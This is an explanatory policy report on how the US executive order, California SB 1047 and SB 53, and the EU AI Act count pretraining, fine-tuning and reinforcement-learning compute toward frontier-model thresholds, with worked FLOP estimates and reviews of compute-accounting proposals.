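# How AI regulations count fine-tuning and post-training compute toward frontier thresholds

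## Training compute and why laws set thresholds by it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, US federal, California and EU officials have written rules that use this total to identify the most powerful models. If a model's total passes a fixed number, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as reporting to a government, publishing safety documents or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

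The rules differ in which compute they count toward the total. These differences hardly mattered when developers did nearly all of a model's training in one large run. Now developers keep training a model after that run, sometimes for as long as it is on sale, and other companies train it further.

### How developers make a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent text on almost any subject.

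At this point it is still an awkward product. It continues text, which is not the same as answering a question or carrying out an instruction. Everything the developer does to the parameters from here on is post-training. Part of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, for instance questions paired with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning: the model generates attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software shifts the parameters toward whatever scored well. Developers use these methods to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. More recently they have used them to teach models to reason at length before answering. (Some legal texts say "fine-tuning" when they mean all of post-training, which causes trouble later.)

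A developer can repeatedly train a released model further and release the result as a new version, all from the same pretraining run. Outsiders can do the same if the developer publishes the model's parameters. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that many companies build on such "open-weight" models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Dozens of models from different companies can derive from one pretraining run. The model that someone trains further is called the base model, and a base model and all its descendants form a lineage.

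### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point number is the computer's version of a number with a decimal point, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on such numbers, such as a multiplication. US legal texts refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes arithmetic on whole numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early and detailed defence of setting thresholds by compute, also counts every kind of operation, because the arithmetic that developers use for training could change.

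Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and many writers use "FLOPS" for both. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, runs for a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs a total of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Developers estimate the total rather than tallying each operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the two usual ways of doing it. One starts from the design of the model:

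C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The shortcut suits "dense" models, in which every token uses all the parameters.

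The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips actually reach. The Commission applies this formula to an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10²³ FLOP.

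Most of the thresholds in the laws are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same formula, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, would take a little over nine days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about three months to reach 10²⁶. This uses the Commission's assumptions for the H100 of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can use the design formula before training starts to work out whether a model will cross a threshold, because it knows how large a model it intends to build and how much data it has. Tests of what the model can do have to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler emphasize this advantage. They also emphasize that, with the hardware-based calculation, a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning anything about the customer's methods.

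Training compute is also convenient. The Commission says it favors the measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold mostly exempts small companies and universities.

Laws use training compute as a threshold because it is linked to what models can do. Researchers have found across many training runs that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers put more compute into pretraining, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring broader abilities. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. A developer could avoid the threshold by using less compute, but Heim and Koessler argue that it would then generally get a weaker model, which is a tolerable outcome for the regulator.

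California has written several of these advantages into law. SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a "frontier model" every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, at least for a single planned training run.

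Training compute is a rough measure of danger, as its defenders acknowledge. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. A newer model may also use less training compute than an older one, as in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Models below a threshold can still raise concerns. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, mention models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that fell short of California's threshold, although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

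Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify which models to examine, and to decide what a developer must do about a risk by other means, such as tests of the model. EU law works roughly this way. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class, and the Commission may put a model below the threshold in that class.

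### The four instruments and where they stand

Four texts matter most for the question of how to count. Two of them have no legal force today.

| Instrument | Date | Main threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | Revoked, January 2025 |
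| California SB 1047 | Passed by the legislature in August 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Would have brought safety duties, including a shutdown capability, and new liability for harms | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Act 2024; guidelines July 2025 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026; guidelines not binding |
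| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model and incident reports to the state; for the largest companies, also a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The American order was the first of these. Its thresholds were provisional and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). A new order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and another at the end of that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order (Federal Register, 2025). Under a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered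 frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. That definition does not use compute, and participation by developers is voluntary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after critics attacked its liability rules and its requirement for shutdown controls, among other things. The bill is included in this comparison because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

SB 53, the lighter replacement, applies most of its requirements to companies that have both a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, and reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed 10²⁶. Other states have imitated the law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states that have enacted oversight of frontier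 AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) still treats which companies such laws should cover as one of the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

The EU threshold is ten times lower and the penalties are much larger. Providers have had duties under this part of the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the detail on counting is in the guidelines, which are not binding.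 Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Compute that comes after the large run

When officials drafted the first of these rules, the choice of which compute to count seemed minor. Pretraining then made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining. They argued that the scaling laws described only pretraining and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Fine-tuning compute would also be burdensome to measure, since developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at companies that weren't involved in building the original.

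That was reasonable advice for the models of the time, but Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The compute they left out could therefore have a large effect despite being small in FLOP. Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models gives an example. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% more compute, scored 77%, partly because it also took longer to produce each answer. In Epoch AI's judgement, using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

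The 1% figure no longer holds either, because developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that frontier AI laws largely assume that more capable models come from larger pretraining runs, and that developers' turn to other methods threatens to undermine those laws just as they arrive.

Suppose a developer stops pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, and releases the model. Over the next year it runs four rounds of reinforcement learning on the model, each using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and releases each result as a new version. No single run crosses the threshold, but together they use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone has to decide whether the developer has crossed the threshold and, if so, with which version. If a different company ran the last two rounds, someone also has to decide which company that compute counts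 toward. Under the laws in the table, a wrong answer means a missing report or an unnecessary one. If a government used the same threshold to ban training during a pause, the answer would determine whether the work could continue at all.

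## How post-training compute is calculated and how large it has become

In the example above, each round of reinforcement learning used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A real developer would find that number harder to calculate than its pretraining total. Pretraining text already exists, and the model generally learns from all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text, and the developer may discard much of it before the model learns from the rest. Generation, scoring and learning all take computation, so a rule that specifies only "compute used for training" leaves room for dispute over which steps count.

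### One round of reinforcement learning, step by step

The usual estimate goes token by token, as in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Generating one token takes only the forward pass, about 2 × P operations, and learning from it takes the full 6 × P, as in pretraining. Some methods add another 2 × P: an unchanged copy of the model reads the same text, and the training software uses the comparison to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. (In models that aren't dense, P means the active parameters, the ones the model uses for any given token.)

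Suppose a model has 10¹¹ active parameters and its developer gives it 10⁶ prompts, such as programming problems. If the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt and each attempt is 10⁴ tokens long, it generates 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens in total.

Generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹ = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

Learning from every rollout: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹ = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP

Training doesn't always use every rollout to update the model, though. Many methods compare a model's attempts at the same prompt. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the training software can skip them. This becomes more common as the model improves. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, describes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* a model that began to solve most of its training problems, so the company had to keep selecting and creating harder ones.

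If the developer in the example learns from only a tenth of the rollouts, the learning cost falls by nine tenths and the generation cost stays where it was:

| | Learning from every rollout | Learning from one rollout in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Learning | 9.6 × 10²² FLOP | 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Total | 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Share that a count of learning alone would miss | 25% | 77% |

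Scoring the rollouts adds to this total. A program that runs the model's code against a set of tests adds almost nothing, but a second AI model that reads and grades each rollout can add a lot. If the grader is as large as the model in training and reads every rollout once, it adds another 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, and in the one-in-ten case learning falls to 13% of the total. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats generation, learning and scoring as three competing uses of one budget. The total alone doesn't show whether a developer trained a small model for a long time or a large one briefly, or whether it scored the rollouts with a simple program or a large grader model.

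The example's 10⁴ tokens per rollout is also low by current standards, as Cursor mentions rollouts that span hundreds of thousands. With 300,000 tokens per rollout and everything else the same, the round would take about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer trained the model on all the rollouts. This is still an underestimate, because the 2 × P and 6 × P shortcuts leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

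### Compute at the edge of training

Some of the computation in a modern post-training run doesn't fit neatly into generation, learning or scoring. To correct a particular mistake, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor's software inserts a hint into the text at that point and trains the model to respond without the hint more as it does with it. This takes extra passes through the model. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor. In one kind of task, the model in training has to rebuild a feature that an AI agent has deleted from a working program. The agent's work also uses compute, before the first rollout.

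Reinforcement learning on real customer interactions is a harder case for regulators. Cursor says it deploys versions of Composer, uses people's responses as the reward, and releases an improved version several times a day. The rollouts are the product's ordinary answers to customers. If generation counts toward training compute, some of the compute used to serve customers must count too. If it doesn't, a developer could do much of its generation without having it counted.

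Researchers who compare training methods seem to have settled on counting the compute used for generation, at least when they need a fair comparison. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes both generation and learning in its compute for reinforcement learning. It also includes midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model reads more selected text. Midtraining can be labeled late pretraining or early post-training, and the label matters mainly when a rule counts only one of the two.

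The hardware method from the previous section (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) does not fully avoid these problems. Chip time is counted the same way whatever the chips are doing, but utilisation depends on the task. Chips that generate text reach a much smaller share of their peak speed than chips that train on existing text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

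At the European Commission's example figure of 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips running reinforcement learning for thirty days would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold. At Epoch AI's lower utilisation range for reinforcement learning, they would perform between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.1 × 10²⁴, which is well under it. Because utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, reinforcement learning's share of a developer's compute spending overstates its share of the operations. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two stages, a company that divides its chip time equally between them does only a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

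### Post-training's share of the total

Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor doesn't explain how it calculated this figure or say whether it refers to operations, chip time or money.

Composer 2.5's training compute can be roughly estimated from that of its base model, Kimi K2.5. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to Kimi's announcement. The technical notes *Kimi K2.5* put the model's active parameters at 32.6 billion. By the 6 × P × D formula, the extra tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 was also trained on around 15 trillion tokens, so the base model's total comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding any reinforcement learning that Moonshot did. If that is 15%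 of Composer 2.5's compute, then Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, of which Cursor's part was about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

In *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, the pseudonymous Twitter user elie (2026) gave a higher estimate. It equates Composer 2.5's compute budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, or 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either calculation could be off by a factor of two or more, but both put Composer 2.5 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Its base model, by the first calculation, was below 10²⁵. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, which would be 4–7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on these estimates.

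Post-training for the company's earlier Composer 1.5 had already used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, according to Digital Applied, a digital agency's blog.

Cursor's 85% is a poor guide to the share at the largest developers, because Cursor started from a base model that another company had trained with little compute by frontier standards. The same 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training on a base model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 25% of the total.

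The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. The estimate of under 10% for o1 dates from 2024. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that OpenAI then kept the same base model, GPT-4o, for o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. If they are right, post-training's share of the total compute behind these models grew over that period, because each further round added post-training compute while pretraining compute stayed fixed, but we can't tell from this how much it grew.

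Another approach is to use experiments on small models to find the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits scaling laws to such experiments, then finds the combination of model size and split that performs best at each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the trend may not hold at that scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a much simplified mathematical model of training and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and later falls. Pretraining gets the largest share in its results.

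Commercial developers have a reason to depart from these optimal splits, because when they build another release on an existing base model, they only have to pay for the new post-training.

There may also be a limit to how long this growth can continue. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, compared the gains OpenAI's reasoning models made from more reinforcement learning with those from more compute per answer. To match the gain from using 100 times more compute per answer, developers typically had to scale up reinforcement learning 10,000 times. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in compute per answer. Ord argues that such large increases were feasible only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Multiplying it by 100 raises total training compute by about a tenth if it starts at 0.1% of the total,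 but multiplying it by just 10 raises the total more than fivefold if it starts at half. This suggests that reinforcement learning's share will rise more slowly once it is comparable in size to pretraining, although better methods could change how much reinforcement learning is needed for a given gain.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

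This total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter. The figure therefore bounds pretraining and reinforcement learning together, but we can't tell from it how compute was split between them. For a model at 9 × 10²⁵, the post-training share could be 10% or 60%.

The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of frontier models from public information, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without making the statement false. Nesov had earlier guessed that the mid-sized Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now considers a figure about four times lower. About a factor of two comes from assuming fewer chips, and another from the number format. An H100 performs about twice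 as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nesov had assumed 8-bit. A FLOP total counts either kind as one operation. The developer knows which format it used, but outsiders who estimate compute from its hardware can be wrong by a factor of two for this reason alone.

Anthropic's data also show differences in capability that a count of pretraining compute alone would miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive models, had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. The test set-ups differed somewhat,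 so small gaps like the one between 130 and 133 don't mean much, but the twelve-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

Anthropic's disclosure puts most of the 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ even with post-training included, so counting post-training would not by itself have put them over a legal threshold set at that number. Legislators chose the threshold to catch the most capable models, but models that rank among the most capable in the world can fall below it. The compute that a legal definition would add to Anthropic's total, such as the compute behind synthetic data or a larger model used as a teacher, could move some of the Claude models over the threshold.

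### Proposals for a standard method

Developers' compute figures are hard to compare as long as each company decides what to include. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of only two published sets of guidelines for compute accounting: a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, and a draft of the European Commission's guidelines, which the final version has since replaced. The paper proposes seven principles of its own.

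The first and broadest is that a developer should count all the technical compute it uses in developing the finished system, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. By that standard, the discarded rollouts in the earlier example count in full, and so does the grader. Casper and colleagues object to several narrower practices in the two earlier documents, such as leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a training run, because a developer could arrange its work to fit the exclusions.

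Casper and colleagues worry most about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The new model can become very capable with little training of its own. If the teacher's compute doesn't count, a company could train a large model, keep it private, and sell a distilled copy that stays below the threshold. They say the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations would allow this. The Commission's draft, by contrast, counted the teacher's compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that served as one of its teachers.

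A count this broad needs a limit, which is hard to set for research. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs for released models or to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's analysis of media reports. If a developer had to count every experiment that taught it something useful, its totals could multiply, and it would have to divide each experiment's compute among the models that benefited. Casper and colleagues accept that some of this will stay ambiguous and rely on disclosure to keep developers' counts honest. Epoch AI avoids the problem in its estimates by counting only the final training run.

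Two of the principles take compute out of the total. One lets developers leave out the compute behind open resources they obtained for free, on the grounds that anyone can get those capabilities without effort and records of how the resources were made are often poor. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same. Cursor would then count only its own compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁵, and ignore Moonshot's. This changes Cursor's total little, but a company that adds a small amount of training to a very large open model would leave out almost all of the compute behind its model. To stop a developer from publishing its own half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released in, for instance, the previous six months.

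The other exclusion is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exclusion, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to skip safety training. The exclusion is sensible but awkward to apply to post-training, because a single reinforcement learning run may reward a model both for solving problems and for refusing dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exclusion in a form an auditor can check, and only work with no side effect on capabilities would qualify.

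The remaining principles concern procedure. Developers may use reasonable estimates when they can't get exact numbers, for instance when they buy answers from another company's model and can't see how much compute those took. They must file an itemised report that lists each activity, its purpose and the calculation behind the total. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can spend a lot of money on human-written training data, which takes no compute, or use a lot of compute to generate the data for less money. Regulators should also revise both the thresholds and the methods often, perhaps every three or six months.

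Casper and colleagues suggest that when a family of models differ only by a little fine-tuning, policymakers might regulate the developer or the whole family instead of each model. They don't work out how this would be done.

These calculations depend on records that the developer keeps. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how cloud companies could check them from outside, using a customer's total compute as an upper limit for any one training run. The limit might be fairly tight for a company that rents chips only to train models, but it would be very loose for one that also serves millions of users from the same provider. Reinforcement learning makes the limit harder to tighten because generating rollouts looks much like answering users.

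More recent proposals ask companies to account for all their compute. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of its own operations, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which offers compute allocation as one of three measures that labs could report. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that each company log every computing job in a database. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours, the model and data involved, and whether the purpose was research, monitoring or serving customers. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

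Post-training compute can be measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A company can log these directly, without deciding how many operations a rollout took or whether a discarded one should count. Comparing the log with a threshold in FLOP would still require choosing a utilisation figure for each kind of work. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's plausible range is 5% to 20%.

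## Counting each training run: the 2023 US executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious threat to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order also set provisional compute thresholds.

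Section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on "any model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Neither section 4.2(b) nor the order's list of definitions mentions compute added after pretraining. The list defines "floating-point operation" and "integer operation", but not training, pretraining or fine-tuning. The order does cover any model that someone could easily modify to give it dangerous abilities, but that clause concerns what a model can do and has no bearing on how to count its operations.

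The order is most naturally read as using cumulative counting, which adds the compute of every training stage into one total. The threshold applied to a model, and a model that has gone through both pretraining and reinforcement learning "was trained using" the compute of both. Heim and Koessler similarly define training compute as the operations executed over the whole of training, though they advise regulators to count only pretraining. A developer could have objected that "trained" meant pretraining, which made up nearly all of the compute in 2023 anyway, and nothing in the order settled the question.

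The past tense in "trained using" was also awkward, because the order was supposed to cover companies that only intended to build a large model, and a planned model hasn't been trained yet.

### The proposed reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. As Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains, the existing regulations required companies to report only after BIS sent them a survey, so BIS had to identify those companies first.

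In September 2024 BIS proposed to make reporting automatic. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 2024), would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the US. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and that training all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

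A company would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations. Acquiring a large enough computing cluster would also have required notification, separately from any training run. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as in the usual 6 × P × D estimate.

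Notices were due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, and each had to include everything the company planned for the six months after the due date. BIS would then send questions about the company's training activities, its security, who held the model's parameters, and how the model had done in safety tests. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 more to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven to respond to follow-up questions. A company with no further large runs had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, warned clients that failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

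The look-ahead mattered because large runs can be short. A cluster at BIS's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks, as the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) pointed out. If companies reported only completed activities, BIS might first learn of a run months after it ended.

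### Two readings of "training run"

The rule changed the threshold to apply to each training run instead of each model, so companies needed to know what counted as one run. BIS defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition expressly included pretraining techniques, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data), and fine-tuning techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (learning from scores based on people's judgments of the model's answers).

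Post-training therefore counts as training. Whether a company should add it to pretraining is much less clear.

On one reading, strict per-run counting, each stage is a separate run. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both processes by which the model learns from data, so a company compares the compute for each with 10²⁶ separately. The phrase "any AI model training run" fits this reading well because it suggests that a model can have several runs. Engineers also use "run" for a single planned job with a start and an end.

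On the other reading, all of a model's training is one run. BIS gave "training" and "training run" the same meaning and wrote that training *includes* techniques from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which suggests that both are parts of a single process. The threshold's history also supports this reading. BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions for models, and Mayer Brown told clients that the threshold was the same as the order's, which applied to a model's total compute. But BIS also listed the new wording among its "updated" parameters, so it may have intended a change.

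Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The developer must notify BIS if the two stages count as one run, which totals 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but not if they count as separate runs, since neither exceeds 10²⁶.

The separate-stage reading seems slightly closer to the order's wording, and a developer that relied on it would have had a reasonable defence. Oddly, though, under this reading a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on pretraining alone would have to report, while one that split the same amount between pretraining and reinforcement learning would not, even though the second model might well be more capable.

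The whole-process reading has its own problem when two companies split the training. If one company does the pretraining and another the reinforcement learning, training the model still takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but neither company has conducted a run of that size. BIS required reports from whoever conducted the run and had no provision for assigning one company's compute to another.

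Both readings also need a way to tell where a process begins and ends. Developers may pretrain in phases, change the data partway through, or restart after a hardware failure. The definition has no test for whether such training counts as one run or several. Under the separate-stage reading, a company could exploit this gap by splitting its work into many small runs.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data, and the proposal didn't specify whether generating these rollouts is part of the "process by which an AI model learns" or only a way of preparing the data. In the earlier example where the model learned from one rollout in ten, learning took about 23% of the operations and generation took the rest. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations with those proportions would come to only 2.8 × 10²⁵ if the company counted learning alone. Generation seems to belong in the count,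 since the model couldn't learn in this way without making the attempts, but a company near the threshold would have had a reason to argue for excluding it.

BIS seems to have included post-training deliberately. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed another rule that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models (Federal Register, 2024). A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes that proposal as suggesting a threshold based on "the compute used to pre-train the model". The department had therefore already singled out pretraining in one proposal when it chose, in September, a definition that covered both stages.

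### What per-run counting catches

Per-run counting has the advantage of covering a very large post-training run no matter who made the base model. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model whose pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, then spends 1.2 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pretraining would put this model far below the threshold. Under either reading of the proposed rule, the company would have had to report, because its own run exceeds 10²⁶. It wouldn't have needed to know how much compute the original developer used, which is often hard for an outsider to find out. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 would not have had to be reported, since it took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations by the rough estimate given earlier, a third of the threshold.

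Per-run counting also suits a rule that requires reporting before training, because a company can estimate the size of a planned run. A model's cumulative total is harder to forecast if the company hasn't decided how many more times it will train that model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists the order's reporting requirements among the existing duties to share information before training starts.

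Advance notice still depends on the company having planned the work by a reporting date. Suppose, on the whole-process reading, that the 7 × 10²⁵ model is pretrained from February to May and undergoes reinforcement learning from late July to September. A company that has planned both stages by 15 April reports them then. If it decides on the reinforcement learning only on 20 July, its next notice is due on 15 October, after the work is finished and well after the total passed 10²⁶, which would have happened when the reinforcement learning was 60% done.

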